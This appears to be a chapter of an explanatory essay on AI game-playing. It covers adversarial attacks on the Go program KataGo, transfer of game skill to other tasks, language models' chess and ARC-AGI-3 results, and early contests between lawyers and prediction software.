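No set of Elo ratings can describe the adversary, KataGo and human amateurs together. The adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 steps, which would put its rating about 620 points above KataGo's. Because KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, the formula would wrongly predict that the adversary beats amateurs practically every time. Elo ratings can still summarise results among players who win by playing generally well. KataGo's developers rate each new network against a variety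 of earlier ones "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", and warn that the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks only play each other.

The adversary's search assumed that its human opponents would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo. It won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, though the best human players could expect to win even less often.

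People can use the trick more flexibly than the adversary does. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against an independently run KataGo bot, the top-ranked bot on its server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were set to 100,000 search steps per move. Other players later used the method against several more programs, including FineArt. Because Pelrine could use the same method against different programs, the adversary had found a general strategy rather than just a lucky sequence of moves.

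### Attempts to repair the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions with rings of stones. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 search steps per move, using a slightly different ring.

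Tseng and colleagues tested the defences more thoroughly. They trained fresh adversaries against later versions of KataGo, which had practised on ring positions for longer. They also ran their own nine-round contest. In each round, they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different network design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which information mostly spreads between neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. The new program used a transformer, the design behind most language models, in which every layer can relate any point to any other. With enough search, the program played at about the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

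| Program attacked | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 steps | Adversary's wins at 65,536 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of practice on rings | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of practice | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years of practice | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | Nine rounds against new adversaries | 59% | 42% |
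| Transformer program | Different network design | – | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, and the later ones had trained for longer, so the rising win rates from 2023 to 2024 don't mean that practice made KataGo worse. Each defence worked against known attacks but failed against a new one. In the nine-round contest, teaching KataGo to resist an adversary took about one eighteenth of the computation needed to train the adversary, but the final version still lost to a new adversary. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of its games to the 2022 version it started from.

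One of the new adversaries found a flaw unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones, apparently to capture one back, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture and KataGo's network receives an input that marks such illegal moves. This adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 search steps, a superhuman setting, but did much worse when KataGo searched more. Pelrine reproduced the trick against KataGo with almost no search, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of recorded games, notes that it becomes hard for people to learn at higher search settings.

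The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks cannot be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never face an opponent who punishes a particular mistake. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) documents how this can happen in games where the researchers could check positions against perfect play. In some positions, the player to move should have lost but won because the other copy of the program missed the right reply. The network then learned from the win to rate the position as good.

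A mixed design has done better in a more limited test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 games played by the original adversary. The estimated chance of a successful attack was 24 percent, compared with 70 percent for a purely convolutional network. But they didn't train a new adversary against it, and Tseng and colleagues found that every defence they tried looked good until they trained a new adversary against it.

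According to Wu, KataGo evaluated the vast majority of the troublesome positions correctly by March 2026. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved" because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover by example. KataGo's official training run switched to transformers that August. In their announcements, its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient, but mention no test against ring attacks. Given the result for the earlier transformer program, the switch may not have fixed the flaw.

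### Games with small changes

Researchers can also look for weaknesses without training an adversary, by changing a game slightly and seeing whether the program can still play it. In 2017 a team at the AI company Vicarious trained a program on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The program's performance collapsed when the team moved the paddle a little higher, a change that would hardly trouble a person.

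Later Atari programs have had similar trouble. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested several types of program on simplified versions of the Atari games the programs had trained on. Human players coped with the changes, but the programs' scores dropped sharply, even though the games should have been easier. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the programs had relied on shortcuts, such as cues that worked only in the original version.

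Developers can reduce this kind of failure by varying the training. KataGo uses a single network trained on many board sizes and under several sets of rules. It still misjudges rings of stones, even on a standard board under rules it has played millions of times in training. A program can therefore handle the variations its developers thought of but fail in a situation they didn't foresee.

### Does KataGo lack a concept that beginners have?

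Tseng and colleagues argue that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further, arguing from the same attacks that the programs don't deserve to be called superhuman. The strongest evidence that something is missing comes from the boards that differed by one or two stones. Someone who understands capture counts the empty points around a group whatever its shape, so closing the ring should make no difference. Deep Blue couldn't answer Davis's question about the bishop partly because it had no way to receive a question. That explanation doesn't apply to KataGo, because the researchers tested it on Go positions in its usual format.

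Defenders can reply that people have exploitable illusions too, and Wu says ring-shaped groups also confuse human players at first. But people usually understand after an explanation or a few examples, while KataGo has needed a steady supply of examples. Its volunteers generated about 408,000 training games in one recent week, so even the original 0.08 percent would be more than 300 ring games. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by experience, so the slow recovery counts against KataGo's intelligence more than the original mistake does.

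A second defence is that the attacks do not change KataGo's average strength. This is true, and someone predicting an ordinary game between KataGo and a professional should still bet on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could find a point in a game where an ordinary player, taking over without the benefit of hindsight, would reliably do much better than the program. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over in time would capture the stones inside the ring. So whether KataGo is "superhuman" depends on whether the word describes its usual play or its worst. Its worst play matters more wherever an opponent has a reason to look for mistakes, but not to someone studying Go with it.

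Unlimited practice against an opponent that can't learn is a harsh test. No human champion has faced a challenger who could replay the same game millions of times while the champion forgot every loss. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their adversary did. But the harsh conditions were needed only to find the ring trick, which Pelrine then used in ordinary games against a bot that nobody had trained an adversary to beat. These programs don't learn from the games they play against people, so the bot could lose to him repeatedly in the same way. A human professional who had lost a ring this way would presumably watch for the trick in later games.

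## Tests of whether game skill carries over to other tasks

Whether game skill carries over to other tasks depends on whether one means the trained program, the training method or a general-purpose model. The Go program KataGo can misjudge a ring of stones on the same board it trained on, so there is little reason to expect its skill to help with other tasks. Its training method, however, has produced strong players of many games and a program that proves theorems. General-purpose language models, which were not built for games, have learned to play respectable chess.

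### One method, many training runs

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters, so the shogi copy didn't benefit from anything the chess copy had learned, even though the two games are closely related. The shogi copy trained for 12 hours on 24 million games, and the Go copy for 34 hours on 21 million.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a substitute for the game rules that AlphaZero needs for its search. One part of its network converts the board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible move, and predicts the next set of numbers and any reward. A third part gives move probabilities and an estimate of the final result, as AlphaZero's network does. Together, these let MuZero search through imagined moves without running the real game. Training corrects its predictions of rewards, results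 and good moves, but never requires the numbers to describe the whole board, so the network can leave out whatever doesn't affect play.

MuZero, which learns without being given a game's rules, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. DeepMind also applied the method to 57 Atari games, where it set a new record for average score. However, the game software still supplied the legal moves in the actual position, and DeepMind trained a new network for each game. Each Atari network practised on 20 billion frames, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to complete a long series of steps before earning any points, MuZero scored zero.

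Sokota and colleagues also rebuilt Ataraxos, their Stratego program, for other games. They report that it won all four of its 50-game series of Barrage Stratego, against three of the four top-ranked human players. In Hanabi, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees every hand except their own, and everyone shares one score. Ataraxos set records with every number of players from two to five, and the two-player version needed about a hundredth of the computation used for the previous record. In *dou dizhu*, where one player competes against a team of two, it beat the previous best program. The Hanabi and *dou dizhu* results compare Ataraxos only with other programs, not with human experts.

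The method worked on games with different structures. Hanabi, for example, has no opponent, so a method that relied on having a single opponent with opposite interests would have failed at it. This is good evidence that the method is general, at least for games that a computer can simulate quickly and exactly.

### From games to proofs and reasoning models

Formal mathematics is also easy to simulate. In the proof language Lean, a program builds a proof one step at a time, and software checks whether each step is valid, much as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. DeepMind used this resemblance to build AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's cycle of search and training to proof steps instead of game moves. The link to games is well documented. DeepMind's 2025 paper in *Nature* describes how AlphaProof drew on AlphaZero, and Thomas Hubert worked on both programs.

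AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, but AlphaProof needed problems to train on, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into about 80 million Lean statements. When stuck on a hard problem, AlphaProof could also practise on variants of it. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, the standard of a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to find a solution, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

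Developers of language models have adopted part of the same approach. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that writes several answers to each question along with its reasoning. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code, and training makes the successful answers more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

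DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's but abandoned it. A piece of text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge unfinished reasoning reliably. Like AlphaZero, its model learned through practice with automatically checked results, but that idea is older than AlphaZero.

Outsiders know less about how the leading American models are trained, because the companies don't publish their methods in enough detail for anyone to check claims like Hassabis's that Gemini uses AlphaZero's techniques. Noam Brown, who helped build Libratus and Pluribus, did join OpenAI in 2023 and work on o1, its first reasoning model.

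Because the approach needs a way to check answers, it will probably stop working where there isn't one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on a newer version of Chollet's ARC benchmark, argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Games, proofs and much programming provide that feedback, but few legal disputes do.

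### What a trained player can do elsewhere

A trained network carries over to other tasks much less well than the procedure that trained it, and this is only partly because its inputs fit one game. Blüml and colleagues tested Atari programs on simplified versions of the games they were trained on, and the programs did badly even though the screen and controls were the same.

Human game skill doesn't seem to carry over much to other tasks either. In a trial published in 2016, John Jerrim and colleagues studied 100 English primary schools, half of which gave a class of pupils about 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, those pupils did no better in mathematics than pupils at the other schools. A chess engine that can't do arithmetic is therefore unusual in having no skills besides chess, not in failing to transfer its chess skill.

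### Training language models on games

A language model can process both a poker hand and an algebra problem as text, so researchers can train it on a game and then give it a mathematics test.

In a 2025 project called SPIRAL, Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues had copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play each other at Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker with three cards. They reported that this training alone improved the model's results by 8.6 percent on mathematics tests and 8.4 percent on general reasoning tests. Training it to imitate 25,000 records of expert play helped less. They also found that the model used similar methods in poker and mathematics, such as working through cases one by one. Also in 2025, Yunfei Xie and colleagues used the video game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects to train a model that accepts images, and it improved on mathematics problems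 with diagrams.

It is hard to tell whether the models learned anything useful from the games, because almost any training can raise some models' scores. Rulin Shao and colleagues showed this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the same family as SPIRAL's. They gave it mathematics problems but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have made the model more often use methods it had already learned. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little or nothing.

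Poker could have helped Qwen in the same way. That would help explain why SPIRAL's gain shrank to 2 percent in a model already trained to reason, which presumably had the useful habits. But a later version of the paper also reports gains for Llama models, which are harder to attribute to a peculiarity of Qwen. The most informative comparison would be with a model that plays the same poker games for random rewards.

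Transfer between similar tasks is easier to believe. Lanxiang Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that training a language model on a single game improved its play at games it had not practised and its results on separate planning problems.

### How well general models play

Language models learn about games mostly from text, and until recently they played badly. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for programming contests, ranked leading models by how well they played chess. Chessdom reports that the winner, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated rating of 1686 on the human scale, about the level of an average club player.

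Kaggle has since added other games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 contests among 39 models at ten games, including chess, checkers, poker, a bargaining game and a word game for teams. To save money, the researchers' software stopped pairing two models once it was clear which was better. The researchers combined the results into one rating that weights each game equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). All the researchers work for Google DeepMind or Kaggle, so a win for Google's own model deserves some caution.

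Being good at one game did not guarantee being good at another, as these rankings among the 39 models show:

| Model | All ten games | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 6 | 23 |

Across 39 models, the chess and checkers rankings correlate at about 0.66, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A model that plays one of the games well usually plays the other fairly well, but there are large exceptions.

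A model might rank low at a game because it lacked skill or because it didn't think for long. Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost the same overall rating. Opus 5 won their matches at the board games other than chess, where it wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol. Sol won at poker and bargaining, where it wrote about twice as much as Opus 5.

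Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says that these models, unlike engines such as Stockfish, rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", as people do. That can't fully explain how they play, because Gemini 3 Flash used about 8,700 tokens, or fragments of words, on each chess move, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 1,500. Some of those tokens may describe the position, but Gemini must have used most of its tokens to work out the move.

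#### Chess ratings on a human scale

Kaggle's ratings compare language models only with each other. A hobbyist's leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, also has them play chess programs of known strength, and estimates what their ratings would be among people on the website Lichess. These are the best results for some of the newest models:

| Model | Lichess rating | Likely range | Games |
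|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |

The leaderboard estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon would have a rating of about 2130 from the chess federation FIDE, which is the level of a strong club player and far below that of a grandmaster or any leading engine. The estimates have wide ranges because most of the models have played few games.

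Newer language models are not always better at chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that answers without first writing out its reasoning, has a chess rating of 1643. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, is rated 1587, although it is far more capable at almost everything else. The older model was probably trained on many records of chess games. A chess rating is therefore a poor guide to general ability, even for a general-purpose model.

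Specialised programs also have the advantage in less familiar games. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play at a card game beat open-source language models at it.

### Queen, a language model with an engine inside

Chess engines can't explain their moves in words, and language models can explain moves but choose worse ones. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, combined the two in a program called Queen. After 32 games against chess engines, its estimated Lichess rating was 2697. That is close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster and far above the 2071 they measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. (They tested Sol under different conditions from the hobbyist's leaderboard and got a much higher rating for it.)

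Queen contains a neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The network processes the position, and connecting layers pass its internal calculations to a small language model that started with little or no chess training. Bhaskar and colleagues trained those layers with questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or what moves a knight would have after a given sequence. After this training, Queen answered about 96 percent of the hardest type of question correctly. These questions resemble Davis's about the bishop, but Queen had been trained on such questions.

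GPT-5.6 Sol then supplied about 8,400 examples of explained moves. After learning from them, Queen went through seven rounds of a training cycle modelled on AlphaZero's:

1. Queen explains a position and suggests three promising moves.
2. It separately explains the positions that those moves lead to.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into a new one for the original position.
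4. Stockfish checks whether the new explanation leads to better moves than the old one.
5. Queen trains on the explanations that pass.

Looking one move further ahead improves the explanation, and training teaches Queen to produce the better explanation without looking ahead. This cycle raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697. Unlike AlphaZero, however, Queen had corrections throughout from Stockfish, a much stronger player, which judged its suggestions and supplied a good move when all three were mistakes.

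Bhaskar and colleagues tested how much the engine's network contributed by replacing it with a written list of the pieces and their squares. This version received a rating of 514, which they gave to players that lost all 32 games. They made the comparison before the seven rounds of improvement, so 514 should be compared with Queen's early rating of 1782. A version that kept the engine's network but skipped the questions about the board also got 514. The language model needed both the engine's knowledge and a lot of training to use it.

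Queen does more than repeat the engine's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it picked the engine network's top move only 46 percent of the time. But the other good moves were nearly as strong, so Queen could often choose a different move and still depend on the engine to assess the position.

Queen finds better moves than GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro but explains them less accurately. Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly, compared with 3.61 for its own explanations. Sol may favour its own style, but it also rated Gemini well above Queen.

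Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the same design could work in robotics or computer use, but they tested Queen only on chess. Queen's rating shows that a language model can use the skill of a narrow system, but it doesn't show that a general model became a grandmaster by general means.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

Chess players start with the rules, and language models' training data also includes centuries of chess advice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test what a player can do without either. It consists of 135 small video games with no instructions or stated goal.

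Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure players could not complete the later levels by luck alone.

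According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public. The foundation keeps 55 for tests it runs itself and another 55 for competitions, so developers can't train on them.

#### Scoring and the human baseline

The score rewards players for learning quickly. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, a player who completes a level earns

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the human baseline for the level. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. If the baseline is 20 actions, a program that takes 40 earns 0.25, and one that takes 200 earns only 0.01. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count.

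To find h, the foundation had about ten people try each game for the first time, and it kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. This baseline is the middle number of actions among those who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people completed it. If six of ten people complete a level, in 18, 20, 25, 30, 41 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30, and the four who failed don't affect it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 people took part.

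The foundation announced in March 2026 that humans could solve 100 percent of the games while the best AI models scored below 1 percent. In *momom2's shortform*, the forum commentator momom2 called this comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning the designers had chosen their statistics to get a striking result. The criticism is partly right. The 100 percent figure means only that some people solved each game, so a typical person might not solve them all. Squaring the ratio also makes slow progress look like almost none, and the cap hides how far a very good player exceeds the baseline. But a program that needs ten times as many actions as a person is learning much less efficiently, and learning efficiency is what the foundation wanted to measure.

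#### From under 1 percent to 100

The scores rose within six months. These come from the results page of ARC Prize, apart from the March figure, which is from the foundation's report:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
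| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the increase came from changes in how the foundation tested the models. A model plays through a harness, the software that sends it each screen and returns its chosen action. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected and claimed a much better result with two other settings. Chollet replied that developers may use settings available to all customers, but not a harness made specially for the benchmark. Such a harness can raise scores considerably. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built agent, Tycho, that scored 100 percent on the public games in July, more than a month before GPT-6 came out.

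ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own system for preserving its reasoning and condensing long conversations. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also do badly, so the higher score is probably the better measure of what the model can learn. The standard harness's limit on memory is an example of the superficial limits that Firestone warned about. Even the lower score was far above any model's score in March.

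In one of its runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. It invented a shorthand for recording where objects were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games, and acknowledged that it was wrong. People were still much cheaper. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game, while participants received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

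#### Did the models learn something new?

Developers can't have trained on the hidden games, but they could have trained on similar ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which represent colours as digits. Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the right colours to the digits in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Developers could likewise make thousands of small games in the style of the 25 public ones, and outsiders can't tell whether any have.

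Skill at the older puzzles carried over poorly to the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on the older test and under 8 percent on the newer one, though the way it lost its reasoning accounts for some of that gap. If practice on similar games explains the later scores, the models may have learned to work out small grid games rather than to approach unfamiliar tasks in general.

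Even that would be much broader than AlphaZero's skill. AlphaZero needed millions of practice games, while Astra worked out a game it had never seen in fewer actions than most of the people who completed it. But the ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't include the computation a model uses between moves. It also doesn't include the enormous amount of text the model trained on, which would count against the model under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

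ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, though the player has to discover them.

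## Early contests between lawyers and specialised software

Most legal work has no score, so the people who first tested software against lawyers chose tasks they could mark right or wrong, such as predicting a ruling or finding certain clauses in a contract.

### Forecasting the Supreme Court from six facts

The US Supreme Court mostly hears appeals, and it usually either affirms the lower court's ruling or reverses it. Ruger and colleagues used a statistical model and a panel of legal experts to forecast the outcomes for the term that began in October 2002. They posted both sets of forecasts online before the Court heard each case.

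Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, a shorter article by the same four researchers, explain how the model worked. It used six facts about each case:

- which regional appeals court, or circuit, the case came from
- the area of law
- the type of party appealing
- the type of party on the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
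- whether the appeal called a law or practice unconstitutional

The researchers used 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices to build decision trees, which are short sequences of questions that end in a forecast. Two trees estimated whether the justices were likely to be unanimous. If they weren't, nine more trees each forecast one justice's vote.

The first test in the tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote, was whether the lower court's ruling was liberal. If it was, the tree forecast that she would vote to reverse, without using any other facts. In 2003 the Court ruled on two affirmative action programmes at the University of Michigan, one for the law school and one for undergraduates. The six facts were the same for both cases, so the tree forecast the same vote in each. O'Connor voted to uphold the law school's programme and strike down the undergraduate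 one, so one of the two forecasts was correct.

The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast cases in their own fields and could consult anything they liked. They did much worse than the model, as the first three rows show:

| Forecaster | Cases right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Experts, counted individually | 101 of 171 forecasts | 59% |
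| Majority of the experts on each case, leaving out ties | 40 of 61 | 66% |
| Someone who always answers "reverse" | About 45 to 50 of 68 | 67–74% |

The last row is an estimate from two counts of the whole term. *9TH CIRCUIT*, a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, quotes a count in which the Court overturned 59 of 80 decisions, or 74 percent. *Nine Justices, Ten Years* (Jackson and Vignarajah, 2004) gives figures that add up to 67 percent. Neither count covers exactly the 68 cases in the study, but the model probably did only slightly better than someone who predicted every time that the Court would overturn the decision. The experts probably did worse than that, which accounts for much of the model's margin over them.

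The experts forecast individual votes slightly better than the model, getting 67.9 percent right against its 66.7 percent. They could still get fewer cases right because some votes matter more than others. A forecaster who misjudges only the deciding justice in a 5–4 case gets eight votes right but the outcome wrong. The experts' forecasts were least accurate for Justice O'Connor.

The evidence for the model's lead is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. If each expert is counted separately, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1 time in 40. Against the experts' majority forecasts, the p-value is 0.07 if ties count as mistakes and 0.26 if the experts are assumed to break ties with their overall accuracy. In July 2003, after the term was over, the researchers also had to correct thirteen of the posted forecasts because a programming error had entered some cases wrongly.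 The correction changed seven forecasts from wrong to right and left the decision trees the same. Washington University in St. Louis (2003) published the correction and the code.

#### Winning without legal reasoning

Martin and colleagues call their model "essentially nonlegal". It did not use precedents, the wording of statutes or the Court's own explanations of its past decisions. Its decision trees were simple enough for anyone to work through by hand. A system can therefore beat experts at a legal task without anything resembling legal reasoning, and a win of this kind is almost no evidence of general intelligence.

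Legal knowledge did help in some cases. The experts predicted every justice's votes better than the model did in eight cases about judicial power, which mostly depended on technical points of procedure. *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (Sherry 2004) reports that in those cases the experts got 95 percent of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's votes right, while the model got one in eight. Sherry, a law professor, could find nothing in common among the circuits whose rulings the model predicted O'Connor would affirm, and wondered whether its success in predicting her votes was a fluke.

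The trees could not settle that question in later terms, because they were fitted to one set of nine justices and the Court's membership began to change in 2005. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) built a model that could handle new justices. It correctly predicted 70.2 percent of about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015, using only earlier cases to forecast each term. The Court affirmed about 60 percent of the time over that period, so the model was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a constant guess that the Court would affirm.

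Supreme Court decisions from recent decades have been harder to predict. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, found that always predicting a win for the party that appealed would have been right 68 percent of the time since 2000. None of the models they tested could beat that rule using only the basic facts of a case. Their own model reached 74 percent once they added information from the oral arguments.

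People who pool their guesses and can follow the arguments in court forecast better than the 2002 experts did. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reports that such crowds consistently beat algorithms until recently. His model, which learns from briefs, lower-court opinions and argument transcripts, got 82 percent of cases right in the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76 percent for a crowd on a forecasting website. Recent terms have had 50 to 60 cases, so the difference is only about three cases. The crowd still predicted individual votes better, getting 80 percent right to the model's 74.

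### CaseCrunch and the insurance complaints

CaseCrunch's program won a contest in October 2017 by a much wider margin, but the company disclosed less about how it won. The lawyers and the program read descriptions of real complaints about payment protection insurance, with names and dates removed, and predicted whether the Financial Ombudsman had upheld them. The company says in Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown* that 112 lawyers registered and made 775 predictions in a week, or about seven each.

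The lawyers got 483 predictions right, or 62.3 percent. (Some news reports gave 66.3 percent, which doesn't fit the count.) The program got 20,174 right out of 23,291, or 86.6 percent. The lawyers' predictions can have covered only a small fraction of the complaints used to test the program. If that fraction were a random sample, though, chance would account for only three or four points of the 24-point gap.

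#### Had the program seen the answers?

A program's score means little if the test includes cases it learned from, because it may have memorised them. Legal IT Insider reports that the ombudsman gave CaseCrunch data on 23,291 complaints, the same number that its program was scored on. It is therefore unclear which complaints the company used for training.

The developers could legitimately have scored the program on every complaint by dividing the data into ten parts, training the program on nine, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. CaseCrunch called its figure "validation accuracy", which usually means accuracy on data kept out of training. But developers also use validation data to choose between versions of a program, which can make the chosen version look better than it is. The company promised a research paper on its approach, and its announcement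 did not explain how it had divided the complaints.

Even a score on unseen complaints is hard to interpret without knowing what share of them the ombudsman upheld, which CaseCrunch did not announce either. If the ombudsman had upheld exactly half, always predicting the same outcome would score 50 percent, and the program would have avoided 73 percent of the mistakes made that way. If 80 percent of complaints had the same outcome, the program would have avoided only a third of the mistakes made by always predicting it. Always predicting the more common outcome would have beaten the lawyers if that outcome accounted for more than 62.3 percent of complaints.

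#### Lawyers outside their field

Ralph Cox, a patent litigator who attended the announcement, objected that the computer had an unfair advantage because it had the whole database, while the lawyers had little time and no real experience of these complaints. Nadia Abdul of CaseCrunch conceded that this had worried the team. The company had also said that the subject matched most participants' background. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cox's description, or with the team's own account of looking for a subject that lawyers could pick up quickly.

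The lawyers had links to the official rules for deciding complaints and could look up sample cases. They worked unsupervised, so nobody could tell who had used these resources and who had guessed. People who handle such complaints for a living would have been a better human baseline, because they learn from experience which ones succeed. CaseCrunch's result still suggests that general legal training is a poor substitute for thousands of past complaints with known outcomes.

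CaseCrunch attributed the result to the program's better grasp of "non-legal factors", which its announcement didn't identify. These may have included real patterns in the ombudsman's decisions, such as a tendency to believe certain kinds of customer, as well as clues in the wording of the case descriptions. The descriptions came from cases the ombudsman had already decided, and someone who knows the decision may describe the facts in a way that hints at it. A program that had read thousands of descriptions could pick up such hints, but they wouldn't help a lawyer advising a new client.

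### LawGeex and the five agreements

In February 2018, after two months of testing, the contract-review company LawGeex published a study comparing its program with 20 lawyers. It chose lawyers with experience of reviewing non-disclosure agreements, in which businesses promise to keep each other's information confidential. Law professors and senior lawyers listed 30 issues that might appear in such agreements. The lawyers and the program then had to find the relevant issues in five real agreements from the files of Enron, the collapsed energy company. LawGeex says its program had never processed these agreements.

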